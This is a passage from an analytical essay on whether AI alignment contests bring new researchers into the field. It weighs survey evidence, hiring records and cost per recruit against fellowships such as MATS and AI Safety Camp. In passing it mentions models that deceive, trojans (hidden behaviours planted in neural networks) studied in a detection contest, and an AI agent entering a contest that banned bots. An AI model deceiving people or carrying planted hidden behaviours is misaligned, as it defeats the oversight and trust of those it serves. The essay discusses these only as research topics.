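Computer security is a closer comparison, because organizers there openly use competitions to recruit. In *Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks and its Relationship with Cybersecurity Competition*, Wee, Bashir and Memon surveyed 195 former contestants in a New York University competition in which teams race to find a digital key hidden in a computer network. Forty-five percent of them worked in the field. They gave an average score of 3.59 out of 5, between neutral and agreement, when asked whether competitions had been a major factor in their career decisions.

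The survey had no comparison group, so nobody can tell from these figures how many would have gone into security anyway. Wee and colleagues also warn that people with bad experiences were less likely to reply and that memories change. Contestants mostly said they took part to solve problems and improve their skills, and learning about careers came last among the reasons offered. This reason mattered more to first-time contestants than to those who had returned at least twice, so an employer looking for recruits might do best to approach newcomers.

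*Profiling cybersecurity competition participants* (Bashir, Wee and colleagues, 2017), an earlier survey of 588 contestants from the same competition, found that people who were more confident in their abilities and more interested in investigative work were more likely to choose a security career afterward, as one would expect if the competition mainly attracted people already suited to the field. Wee and colleagues also cite a study in which another competition raised the interest of contestants who already had the skills.

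Research on school competitions deals with prior interest more directly. *The influence of students' participation in STEM competitions* (Miller, Sonnert and Sadler, 2017) used a survey of 15,847 American university students in compulsory English courses, so the sample wasn't limited to people studying science. Students who had entered a science or technology competition were more likely to want a career in those subjects at the end of high school, even after accounting for their earlier interest. The link depended on the subject of the competition.

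That is better evidence of an effect than the security surveys, but the students being compared still weren't otherwise identical. Two students can report the same interest in science when only one is willing to spend every weekend building a robot. That student is more likely both to enter a robotics contest and to become an engineer. Grinnell and colleagues reviewed other studies of American students and concluded that competitions mainly keep interested students interested and do less to attract the rest.

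Contests could still matter a great deal for alignment by keeping people who are already interested. Someone who reads about the subject in the evenings may lose interest after a year without encouragement. If a contest prevents that, the person is a counterfactual recruit despite their prior interest. The surveys can't show how often this happens, but it would be a mistake to assume that every entrant with a prior interest would have stayed anyway.

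### DARPA's vehicle challenges

OscarD credited DARPA's driverless vehicle races, which began in 2004, with bringing talent into that field. DARPA (2014) reports that 195 teams entered the second race, in 2005, and that five vehicles finished the 132-mile desert course. Stanford's team won the $2 million prize. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, 11 teams had to drive through a mock city among other moving vehicles, and six finished.

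Companies later hired heavily from these teams. In 2009 Google's co-founder Larry Page asked Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, to assemble a group to work on self-driving cars. According to New Equipment Digest, Thrun's first hires had all taken part in the Urban Challenge. Bryan Salesky, who was on the Carnegie Mellon team that won that race, later co-founded Argo AI, which attracted large investments from Ford and Volkswagen, according to The Star's *Self driving car firms rooted in US government competition* (2019).

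This is excellent evidence of talent-scouting, because Google needed people who could make a car drive itself and the challenge had publicly shown who they were. The evidence that the races created new engineers is weaker. Salesky's team came from Carnegie Mellon, a leading center for robotics, and several of his teammates might have built robots anyway. Kyle Vogt is closer to a newcomer. Shift Magazine (2019) lists him as an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he and other students built a self-driving pickup truck for the 2004 race. He later co-founded Cruise, a self-driving company that became part of General Motors.

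These stories start from successful companies and work backward. Measuring the contest's effect would require starting with all 195 teams and a comparison group. Sigurdson's 2021 dissertation on the 2005 race came closest. It covered more than 1,600 scientists, both participants and non-participants. Over the ten years after the race, participants' number of different co-authors per year rose 31 percent relative to matched non-participants. They were also more likely to publish with people from other disciplines. The race probably changed whom participants worked with, but co-authorship doesn't show whether they would otherwise have left the subject.

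The races may also have helped to create the jobs. When Salesky competed in 2007, there was hardly a self-driving industry for him to join. The formula for individual entrants leaves out this effect, because a new industry also raises the chances of people who never entered working in the field. Creating the jobs also took an employer with money. By 2009 the recession had cut the car industry's research budgets, and General Motors, the Carnegie Mellon team's main corporate sponsor, had filed for bankruptcy protection, but Google still had plenty to spend. Without a similar employer, an alignment contest could find equally able people for whom there were no jobs in the field.

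### Asking researchers what brought them in

Another approach is to ask people who already work in a field why they joined it. Grinnell and colleagues cite two surveys of this kind on science fairs. In one, run by Microsoft, about 5 percent of students said that fairs had got them interested in science and technology. In the other, at a university in Queensland, 7 percent gave fairs as the reason.

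These figures are low partly because most students never had the chance to take part in a fair. In a separate survey by Grinnell and colleagues, about 60 percent of undergraduates in the biosciences had gone to high schools that had no fair. About six in ten of the rest had taken part, or roughly a quarter of all the students. If a quarter of the students in the Microsoft survey had also taken part, about one in five of those participants would have named the fair as what drew them in. The surveys covered different students, so this is only a rough estimate.

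A survey of safety researchers would need the same correction. Only about 165 people entered the ELK prize, so even if contests worked well for the people who entered, they could be the main reason for very few careers in the field. The survey should ask researchers whether they had ever entered a contest, as well as what brought them into the field. It should also let them give more than one reason, because someone who read a blog post in 2020, entered a contest in 2022 and won a fellowship in 2023 would probably name the fellowship if allowed only one answer. The survey would still miss everyone who entered a contest and never joined the field.

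## How well a contest entry predicts a good researcher

An organization that hires from a contest has to judge from one piece of work how well someone would do a job. Winners are probably more likely than other entrants to make strong researchers, but most winners could still be poor hires if strong researchers are rare among entrants. No organizer seems to have published the figures needed to check this. Three contests offered a route to a job, and none has reported a hire. Judging people by their entries has also become harder because AI can now do much of the work.

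### What a prize adds to an employer's estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest and 2 percent of them, or 20, would make strong researchers. The judges give prizes to 80 percent of those 20 people and to 15 percent of the other 980. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a winner is strong:

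(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.15) = 0.016 / 0.163 = 0.098

About one winner in ten is strong. These judges are fairly good, since a strong entrant is more than five times as likely to win as any other entrant. But the others outnumber the strong entrants 49 to 1, so they still win most prizes.

The prize rate in the invented example is 16 percent, the same as in the ELK contest, where 32 of 197 proposals won, but this match doesn't show that the example's other numbers are right. If ARC had chosen 32 winners at random, the prize rate would have been the same, and winners would have been no better on average than other entrants. ELK's entrants may also have been much stronger than those in the example. If 10 percent of entrants were strong and the judges did as well as in the example, 37 percent of winners would be strong.

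An employer can identify strong researchers much more reliably by testing the winners again. For example, an interview might pass 80 percent of strong people and 20 percent of the rest, and a ten-week trial might then pass 90 percent of the remaining strong people and 10 percent of the others.

| Stage | Strong people left | Others left | Share who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 20 | 980 | 2% |
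| Prizewinners | 16 | 147 | 10% |
| Passed the interview | 13 | 29 | 30% |
| Passed the trial | 12 | 3 | 80% |

The contest's main use here is to reduce the number of interviews from 1,000 to 163. But four of the 20 strong people win nothing, so an employer who interviews only winners will never meet them.

The table assumes that the tests' errors are unrelated. But if an interviewer only asks winners about their entries, someone who got a good idea from a friend and learned to explain it may pass both the contest and the interview. Giving winners a new problem would be a better check.

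### How far to trust the judges

The organizer of the Distillation Contest gave the fullest account of how judges reached their decisions. Five people who worked in alignment judged the contest, and each entry went to two of them. They scored it on qualities such as depth of understanding and clarity, could add unlimited points for any strength the other criteria missed, and gave an overall mark out of ten. The organizer divided each score by that judge's average to avoid penalizing entries that went to a harsh judge.

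Both judges rated 19 of the 48 entries above average, which may reflect some agreement between them or only chance. If each judge rated half of the entries above average, chance alone would produce about 12 such entries. But a few terrible entries can pull an average down, and if each judge rated 63 percent of the entries above average, chance would produce 19. The judges split on some other entries, including one that won $500 after the organizer found an error in the record of its scores.

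The organizer also asked for feedback from John Wentworth, the alignment researcher whose call for more explanations of this kind inspired the contest. He thought the winner was at about the right level for the mentoring program MATS. This is encouraging, since the winner was a student and the judges had seen only an essay. The essay explained Wentworth's research, so he was well placed to notice mistakes, though he may also have been inclined to like it.

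But this was a verdict on only one person, at the top of the ranking. To test the ranking, Wentworth would also have needed to read some losing entries without knowing where they had placed. Explaining a research program well is also different from coming up with one.

In the ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) told entrants that failing to win wasn't "a consistent signal about the value of a proposal". ARC admitted that it had judged unevenly, and a prize also depended on which objections it had already published. Several people proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers varied with what was happening in the vault. ARC objected that the reporter could choose at random among stories that fitted the video. It had already listed that objection, so even the best of these proposals earned only an honorable mention. For another group of proposals, ARC found it "a little bit ambiguous"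 whether its objection was new.

Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and ARC had not expected them to be so similar. Of the 31 eligible winners in its final list, 17 had won for the same basic idea. Coming up with the same idea as professionals in a few days shows real promise. But the idea is little help in telling those 17 people apart, and some of them may have picked it up from other entrants in Berkeley.

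One organizer of a 2023 essay contest at Open Philanthropy said that a different panel of its own employees might have chosen different winners. Still, some people do well with several panels. Thane Ruthenis won prizes in the ELK contest and AI Alignment Awards, and one of the top four prizes in an essay competition on using AI for philosophy, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*.

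This is unlikely to be luck. If all three contests had picked winners at random, someone with one entry in each would have had about one chance in 2,300 of winning all three, and few people can have entered all three, because the essay competition had only 90 entries. The judges were evidently responding to some lasting ability. It may be an ability to do research or only an ability to write what contest judges like, and winning more prizes wouldn't show which it is.

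### Contests with a job attached

ALTER's $50,000 prize was the one most closely tied to hiring. In September 2022 its organizer, almost certainly Vanessa Kosoy, called hiring the "foremost reason" for the contest, though ALTER didn't guarantee anyone a job. Kosoy had written an essay on the learning-theoretic research agenda that the prize was meant to advance.

An entry had to include a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new mathematical definition. Four judges would each give it up to 4 points, and it needed at least 12 of 16 to win. ALTER promised no mentoring, partly because it wanted to find people who could work with little guidance. Anyone who met this standard would already have done part of a researcher's job, so their entry would have been much better evidence of research ability than a short proposal.

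ALTER received one entry in just over a year and judged it insufficient, so the contest produced no winner to hire. One reader had commented that they were "far from good enough" to contribute. ARC had worried about good candidates ruling themselves out, but this reader may well have been right. ALTER made it very unlikely that a weak researcher would win, but in doing so attracted almost no entrants.

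OpenAI set contestants a much easier task in 2023, when it formed a safety team called Preparedness to study catastrophic risks. It asked the public for less obvious ways people could misuse advanced AI. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, up to ten winners would each receive $25,000 in credits for using its models, and the company would look for team members among the top contenders. It received hundreds of entries and later named nine of the ten winners, but did not report hiring any of them.

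About 70 percent of entrants wrote about the danger of AI making malicious people more persuasive, but none of the nine winning titles mentions persuasion. OpenAI marked entries partly on uniqueness, so an entrant could identify a serious danger, explain it well and lose because many others had chosen it too. That criterion suits a company looking for dangers it has overlooked, but is less suitable for choosing staff, who will spend much of their time on dangers everyone knows about.

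OpenAI's next hiring contest was for AI research in general, not safety. In spring 2026, entrants tried to train the best language model that would fit in 16 megabytes, with ten minutes of training on eight powerful chips. OpenAI's launch page, *Parameter Golf*, described the contest as a way to find people "we'd want to hire" and said that standout participants might get an interview. Sherry's *Want a Job at OpenAI?* called the reward a full-time job, but OpenAI's official terms left any opportunity to the company's sole discretion, "regardless of any results displayed on the leaderboard".

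OpenAI planned to hire a small group of junior researchers in June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt*. OpenAI aimed its advertisement, *Research Scientist / Research Engineer, Early Career Cohort*, at students and recent graduates who had proved their ability in "elite competitions and challenges". Recruits would start with a month of intensive training. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* called the contest a "meaningful talent discovery surface" but gave no number of interviews or hires.

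| Contest | Recruiting for | Offer to the best entrants | Response | Reported hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTER prize, 2022 to 2023 | Alignment research | $50,000 and consideration for a job | 1 entry | None, as nobody won |
| Preparedness Challenge, 2023 | OpenAI's safety team | $25,000 in credits and possible recruitment | Hundreds of entries | No figure |
| Parameter Golf, 2026 | General AI research at OpenAI | A possible interview | Over 2,000 entries from over 1,000 people | No figure |

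OpenAI may have hired people through either of its contests without announcing it. Companies seldom explain how they found an employee, so the lack of hiring figures is weak evidence that neither contest led to a hire.

### How ARC recruits now

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now hires researchers mainly through visiting positions, which it offers all year and which usually last ten weeks. Most of its team members join as visitors first. ARC also considers direct hires for permanent posts, but holds them to a much higher standard.

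The Alignment Research Center (ARC) selects even its visitors through three hours of mathematics and computer science puzzles at home, a half-hour phone call and a day of on-site interviews, according to its job advertisement, *Researcher*. ARC expects to invite about half of its visitors to stay full time, the same estimate it gave when recruiting in 2023, the year after the ELK contest.

Even after the puzzles, the call and the interviews, ARC expects only about an even chance that a visitor will suit the job. This forecast may reflect limits on ARC's budget as well as doubts about the visitors. But if it is roughly right, ARC would have far more doubt about someone it knew only from a contest entry. ARC did hire one ELK winner, Jacob Hilton, but he had already worked at OpenAI, so ARC could judge him on much more than his proposal.

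A trial also lets an employer see how someone reacts to criticism or to being stuck, while a contest entry usually shows only the result. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a two-week visit spent on small research problems that ARC had chosen to suit the visitor's background in statistical physics. It describes the daily work as arguing with colleagues at a whiteboard over hard problems in combinatorics. A contest, though, can reach people who can't leave a job and move to Berkeley for ten weeks.

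A good entry becomes weaker evidence as the employer's research changes. In 2022 an entrant could win with a written proposal for a training method. By 2023 ARC had turned to concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and said it needed people with a strong theoretical background more than before. Someone good at spotting flaws in proposals might have done very well in the contest and then struggled with these problems.

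Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that ARC would "likely grow rapidly" over the following months. ARC is running another contest in 2026, to find better ways of estimating a neural network's average output from its internal structure. The total prize money is over $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the contest is meant to improve ARC's methods and to find out how much AI can contribute, but doesn't mention recruitment. ARC seems to be using this contest to look for solutions, while recruiting through its visiting positions.

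### When AI can write the entry

AI-written entries were once a minor problem. In the essay competition where Ruthenis won a prize, the organizers thought only one of the 90 entries was obviously just the work of a language model. In OpenAI's 2026 contest, the vast majority of entrants mentioned using AI agents, programs that can write code and run experiments by themselves. OpenAI received hundreds of entries on some days, too many to inspect by hand, so it built an AI tool to select which ones its staff should check.

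The most successful contributor was an AI agent, Aiden, built by a company called Weco. It set seven of the 47 official records, while the best human set three. In *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, Jiang (2026) called Aiden "the one candidate they couldn't hire". Jiang runs Weco and has an interest in promoting Aiden, but OpenAI reviewed and reproduced the records. One of the nine entries OpenAI later singled out for praise came from dexhunter, the account Aiden used. OpenAI's terms banned bot-generated entries, so the company either read that rule narrowly or didn't enforce it.

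Almost all the ideas behind Aiden's records came from people. It read research papers and other entrants' work, including notes on ideas they had abandoned as too difficult, and ran about 1,300 experiments in 22 days. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told Sherry that the contest was meant to test whether applicants could "come up with creative ideas". But the entrant with the most credit in the record table was an agent that was very good at carrying out other people's ideas. A recruiter looking for creative people would have had to trace where each idea came from.

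Researchers at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to correct alignment failures, such as deception by a model, and the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. An entrant in an alignment contest with access to such agents could submit excellent work that they couldn't do alone.

In the invented example, suppose that AI help allows 90 percent of strong entrants and 60 percent of the others to produce a prize-worthy entry. If the judges choose at random among those entries, only 3 percent of the winners will be strong, barely more than the 2 percent among all entrants. The same interview, without AI help, would raise the figure to 11 percent. The employer would then need both a prize and an interview to learn about as much as it used to learn from a prize alone.

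The University of Oxford's *Bernard Williams Essay Prize in AI Ethics* (2026) describes an essay contest for Oxford undergraduates, who must submit their own unaided work. The three finalists present their essays at a seminar before the organizers choose a winner. Someone who didn't write their essay will probably find it harder to defend in front of an audience, so the seminar adds something like an interview with little extra effort.

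The Alignment Research Center (ARC) encourages AI use in its 2026 contest and doesn't require entrants to understand their own code. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC promises to judge a method's quality however the entrant found it, though it asks entrants to disclose how they used AI and to label unchecked explanations as guesswork. These rules make sense if ARC wants better methods. But a recruiter could learn more from the written explanation than from the score, because the explanation shows which parts the entrant verified.

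Employers have the same problem with their own tests. Anthropic asked applicants for general engineering jobs, not safety research, to speed up code for a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people completed the test, and dozens of them now work at the company. Hume reported in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that several of the best engineers came straight from undergraduate study, with little experience on paper. Supporters of contests hope to find people like this. But Hume could only see how well the people Anthropic hired did, so nobody knows how many good engineers failed the test.

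Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all the applicants within the four-hour limit, so Hume made the test harder and shortened it to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score on the new version. Hume decided against banning AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and engineers use AI at work. The third version consists of strange programming puzzles that don't resemble the job. Hume regretted this but wrote that a realistic test may no longer be practical.

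A contest organizer who tried the same solution would lose one of the ELK contest's advantages as a hiring test, which was that entrants worked on the problem ARC itself was studying. Another solution is to also test how well entrants use AI. Jiang expects engineers to spend more of their time deciding what an agent should aim for and how to measure its progress. Most contests don't test this, because the organizer sets the goal and the scoring. They may still be useful in hiring for some new jobs. ARC, for example, is inviting interest from engineers who would use AI to automate its research, and someone who had directed agents to a good result in its contest would already have done similar work.

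## What contests cost per recruit compared with fellowships

A contest costs its funder prize money and takes up organizers' and entrants' time. Nobody knows how many people any alignment contest brought into the field, so any figure for cost per recruit depends on a guess. But we can estimate how many recruits a contest would need to match a fellowship that spent the same money: about three for the ELK prize, and far less than one for a small student contest.

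### Prize money and organizers' time

ARC gave out $274,000 in the ELK contest. If the contest produced one counterfactual recruit, that person cost the full amount. Three such recruits would have cost about $91,000 each, and ten about $27,000 each.

| Contest | Money counted | Cost of each if 1 recruit | If 3 recruits | If 10 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK prize | $274,000 | $274,000 | $91,000 | $27,000 |
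| AI Alignment Awards | $75,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 | $7,500 |
| AI Alignment Prize | $60,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Distillation Contest | $9,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 | $900 |

Ten recruits would be about 6 percent of ELK's roughly 165 entrants but more than a fifth of the Distillation Contest's 48, so the lowest costs per recruit in the table are also the least likely.

The sum for AI Alignment Awards is a grant of $75,000 over a year and a half, which Open Philanthropy recommended for a contest on the shutdown problem. The final prizes for that problem came to $39,000. The rest of the grant may have paid for staff, honorable mentions or prizes on the contest's other problem, but Open Philanthropy doesn't break it down.

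The Distillation Contest has the best record of organizers' time. Its organizer spent an estimated 60 to 80 hours on it, and others spent about 70 hours on advertising, fundraising, judging and other tasks. The total was 130 to 150 hours, or about three per entry. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, this time was worth $6,500 to $7,500, nearly as much as the prizes. The organizer thought the effort would be worthwhile if it led a few more people to pursue careers in AI safety.

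ARC doesn't seem to have published how many hours it spent on the entries. At the same three hours per entry, 197 proposals would have taken one person about 15 weeks. ARC had only two researchers at the time, so the contest may have taken a good deal of time away from research, as well as costing money.

### Entrants' time

Karnofsky estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on ELK, including reading the report. If each proposal took that long, all 197 would have taken roughly 3,900 to 5,900 hours, or two to three years of full-time work. The true figure is probably lower, because some people sent several proposals and Karnofsky's hours covered more than one. However, this total leaves out everyone who worked on the problem but never submitted anything.

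Adding the value of these hours to the prize money would count some of the cost twice, since the prizes paid for part of the time. ARC's prize money averaged between $46 and $70 an hour across all the proposals, which is a reasonable wage, but most entrants received nothing.

Some entrants' time is also more valuable than others'. Karnofsky did much of his thinking on walks, and a good part of it felt like leisure. After his first 10 to 15 hours he doubted that he would win anything, but he felt he understood why the problem was hard, which was the main benefit he wanted. A newcomer who spends evenings this way gives up some free time and learns something. But a contest open to everyone can also attract full-time alignment researchers. One who spends a week on an entry gives up a week of alignment research, and can't be recruited because they already work in the field.

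This gives weight to the complaint, from a reader of *We Should Run More EA Contests*, that large prizes draw people away from more useful work. The reader suggested narrower contests, but preferred retroactive awards for work already done. These suit projects that only a couple of people could carry out, where a competition would be pointless, and useful projects that no organizer could have listed in advance. If people trust the judges to recognize valuable work, they have no reason to do less valuable work instead. Retroactive awards also avoid wasting the time of losing entrants. An organizer who mainly wants recruits, though, could more simply keep the contest and exclude anyone who already holds a safety position.

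### What fellowships and courses report

MATS is the largest research fellowship in AI safety. For summer 2026, it offered places to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants. Its autumn fellows got a $5,000 monthly stipend and $8,000 a month for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. Over ten weeks, the stipend and computing alone come to about $30,000. Ryan Kidd, who was raising money for MATS's 2026 programs, put the full cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. He also reported that 80 percent of the people who took part before 2025 now work on AI safety.

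On those figures, MATS pays about $51,000 for each fellow who ends up in the field, or about $102,000 for each counterfactual recruit if half of them would have got there anyway. The money ARC spent on ELK prizes would have paid for between six and seven more MATS fellows, of whom between two and three would be counterfactual recruits, so ELK would have needed about three counterfactual recruits to do as well. The Distillation Contest's $9,000 would have paid for less than a quarter of a fellow, so the contest would have matched MATS if it had a one-in-eleven chance of producing one counterfactual recruit. Counting its organizers' time would raise the required chance to about one in six.

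These comparisons depend heavily on the assumption that half of the fellows would have joined anyway. MATS accepts about one applicant in 18, so the people it accepts probably have good chances elsewhere. If three-quarters of the fellows would have joined without MATS, the cost per counterfactual recruit doubles to about $204,000, and ELK would have matched that with only one or two recruits. Fellows have also often spent dozens or even hundreds of hours on reading and community events before they arrive, which somebody else has paid for.

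MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. In the cohorts it tabulated, between 83 and 100 percent of respondents reported working at an AI safety organization, though its written summary gives a range of 50 to 80 percent or more. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper limit on its impact. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A contest prize can also strengthen a résumé, but a judge who has read only one essay can't provide a detailed reference.

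ARENA runs a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for safety work. It received 571 applications for summer 2026, and 27 people started the course. Of the 26 who finished, six had full-time safety positions, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of them because they were at ARENA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither person was reported to have got the job. Eight of the 26 had already been in safety work or fellowships before the course.

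ARENA's report doesn't give a cost per participant. An earlier edition of the course covered travel and accommodation but paid no stipend, so a place probably costs much less than one at MATS. One participant valued the speed of learning less than the fact that the course "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". A contest deadline can provide some of that motivation, but not the teaching assistants who quickly came to help when participants got stuck.

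BlueDot Impact's courses are much larger and shorter, taking 25 to 40 hours. BlueDot says that 25 percent of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. It has more than 10,000 alumni, so that would be about 2,500 people. But it says on the same page that only "a few thousand" people are working to make AI go well. Either BlueDot graduates make up much of the field, or "impactful roles" covers a lot more than safety positions, or the 25 percent applies to only some graduates.

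BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million and given $12.6 million of it in grants. Dividing the remainder by its 10,000 alumni gives $5,840 each, but this is not the cost per participant, because BlueDot also runs other programs and may not have spent all the money.

### AI Safety Camp

The best evidence on how many recruits would not otherwise have entered the field comes from AI Safety Camp. The camp's organizers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, published in January 2024. Arb looked up 101 people from three online camps, including those who hadn't answered its survey. Twenty-one had published on AI or AI safety afterward but not before. Arb then excluded those with earlier research experience in related fields, which left eight people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

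Arb Research estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants became safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. It assumed about 100 participants a year and a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000. On these assumptions, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000, with a middle range of $12,000 to $30,000.

Eight people is a small number, and Arb had to guess what they would have done without the camp. Its survey gives a lower estimate. Four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the roughly 225 people who didn't reply, the rate is 1.6 percent, and the middle of the cost range becomes about $38,000 to $188,000. Still, looking people up from a participant list avoids the main weakness of alumni surveys, and contest organizers could do the same with their entrants.

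If 5 percent of ELK entrants had become safety researchers, the contest would have produced about eight recruits at $33,000 each, compared with one or two at about $166,000 each if the rate were 1 percent. The lower rate seems more plausible for people who sent in a proposal and never met a mentor, especially since many ELK entrants already worked in the field.

More recent budgets suggest that the camp remains cheap. *Funding Case* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024) requested $40,000 to run 25 projects without stipends, or $300,000 to run 40 with them. For the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp put basic running costs at $126,000. With 100 participants and Arb's conversion rate, that would be $12,600 to $25,200 per recruit.

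A program without stipends relies heavily on participants' unpaid time. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* lists a three-month program with 27 projects and an expected commitment of 10 hours a week, or about 130 hours per person. If one participant in ten became a recruit, each recruit would take 1,300 hours of participants' time, or 2,600 if one in twenty did. The ELK contest would have taken 1,300 to 2,000 hours per recruit if it had produced three. The camp appears to cost much less money per recruit than ELK, but it may not take less of participants' time.

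| Program | Intake | Cost per participant | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 120 offers from 2,200 applicants, summer 2026 | $40,800 for an additional fellow | 80% of pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety |
| ARENA | 27 from 571 applicants, summer 2026 | No figure | 6 of 26 (23%) had safety positions to go to, all offered beforehand |
| BlueDot Impact | Over 10,000 alumni | No figure | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months |
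| AI Safety Camp | 27 projects, early 2026 | About $1,300 on the twelfth edition's budget, if it has 100 participants | AI Safety Camp counts 43 alumni jobs in AI safety |

All four programs report their own outcomes, and even Arb was working for the camp. MATS and ARENA also select participants from a large pool, so their outcomes partly reflect how well they select. An open contest would look worse by comparison even if it changed as many careers.

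### Weekend contests that lead to a fellowship

Apart Research combines a contest with a fellowship. It starts with a hackathon, a weekend in which teams do a small research project and submit a report. Participants with promising projects can enter the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning the idea into a research proposal. The best then get a fellowship of four to six months to produce a paper. This is close to the gradual rewards that Slepnev wanted for beginners, since people get more help at each stage and nobody has to work for months before hearing back.

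By November 2025, Apart had run 45 hackathons, which drew more than 5,000 participants and produced 485 reports. It had supported 105 fellows and counted 30 placements at more than 20 organizations. About 2 percent of participants had therefore become fellows, and there was less than one placement for every 150 participants. Apart narrows the group deliberately, to save its mentoring for the people and projects that seem most promising.

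A hackathon for 300 or more people costs Apart about $12,500, or roughly $40 per participant. A Studio place costs about $1,000 and a fellowship about $5,000. At these prices, Apart's 45 hackathons, 105 fellowships and 45 Studio places would have cost about $1.13 million, or $38,000 per placement. If half of the people placed would have entered the field anyway, each additional recruit cost about $75,000. This figure is somewhat lower than the estimate for MATS, but it excludes donated computing and sponsors' prizes, and earlier events may have cost more or less.

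Apart's examples suggest that hackathons can help with hiring. Apart says Sami Jawhar joined METR, which evaluates AI models, largely because of a hackathon project. Luke Marks, now a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the fellowship had saved him one and a half to two years, so he would count as a speed-up. Apart chose these cases to impress donors, and it admits it has tracked participants at its local sites poorly.

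The hackathons reach newcomers. At one site in Bogotá, 33 people came on the first day and 25 submitted a report, most of them with no earlier experience of safety research. That is a completion rate of 76 percent, compared with 29 percent among people who filled in the Distillation Contest's interest form. The comparison is a bit unfair, since turning up for a weekend takes more commitment than filling in a form, but working in a room with teammates probably helped too.

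### A model that compares contests with other programs

The Center for AI Safety, whose programs included the Trojan Detection Challenge, tried to compare contests with other ways of building the field by measuring them all in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work (2,000 hours) done now rather than later by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. The model adjusts for different kinds of researchers and subjects, and it calculates a program's benefit as the number of QARYs with the program minus the number without it.

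A simplified example in Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) shows how small changes can add up. A program spends $100,000 on 100 researchers, each of whom becomes 1 percent more likely to work on adversarial robustness for a 60-year career:

100 × 0.01 × 60 = 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million

For the Trojan Detection Challenge, the model assumes that half of the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered already worked on trojans, which are hidden behaviors planted in neural networks. Trojan research has a relevance of 10, compared with 1 for adversarial robustness, and the other half's work has a relevance of 0.1. Their average relevance before the contest is therefore 5.05. The contest then moves 2 percent of their research to trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. In the model, engineers, who made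 up a large share of the entrants, don't change what they work on afterward.

| Program | Cost | Benefit in QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Hypothetical prize on power aversion | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
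| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a scientist for 1 year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a PhD student for 5 years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

In the model, the contest is slightly more cost-effective than undergraduate stipends and much more cost-effective than funding a PhD student, largely because it costs only about $300 per participant. The model also includes small changes over participants' whole careers for the contest, but it assumes that the benefit of funding a scientist or student ends when the funding ends. If PhD students usually stay in the field, that assumption understates the benefit of funding them.

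The contest's score depends heavily on the estimated 2 percent shift. If nearly all of the contest's benefit came from later research, a shift of less than about 0.9 percent would make it no better than funding a scientist. The Center for AI Safety based such estimates on answers from people who knew the programs, which it then adjusted for consistency. It called this "not a robust method" and described most of its assumptions as first-pass guesses. It also found that plausible disagreements about which research matters could change the final impact more than a thousandfold. The topic also has a large effect on the score. The hypothetical prize resembles the trojans contest but has $15,000 less in awards and a topic rated 10 times as relevant, and it scores 25 times as well for the money.

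The model also discounts research by 20 percent for each year of delay. Together with adjustments for changes in productivity over a career and for people leaving AI, this cuts the contest's benefit from 360 QARYs to 26. Discounting matters most when comparing professionals with students. The Center for AI Safety explains that, at this rate, a research year today is worth as much as six research years eight years from now, when a current undergraduate might be finishing a PhD. Someone who expected research to become 20 percent more valuable each year would value a research year today at less than a quarter of one eight years from now, and would probably prefer a student contest.

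The Center for AI Safety doesn't seem to have revised these estimates since 2023. In the discussion of Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp, one calculation using the same unit started at 333 QARYs per $1 million for the camp, assuming that a new researcher cost $30,000 and did ten years of useful work. A later comment cut this to about 75 by discounting future work and counting only half of the recruits as scientists. According to that comment, a three-year delay before they started would halve it again. The camp would then score well below the Trojan Detection Challenge, although it has much better evidence of bringing in new people. The contest's score comes mainly from assumed changes in what existing researchers study, so it is weak evidence about recruitment.

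### Contests as a way into fellowships

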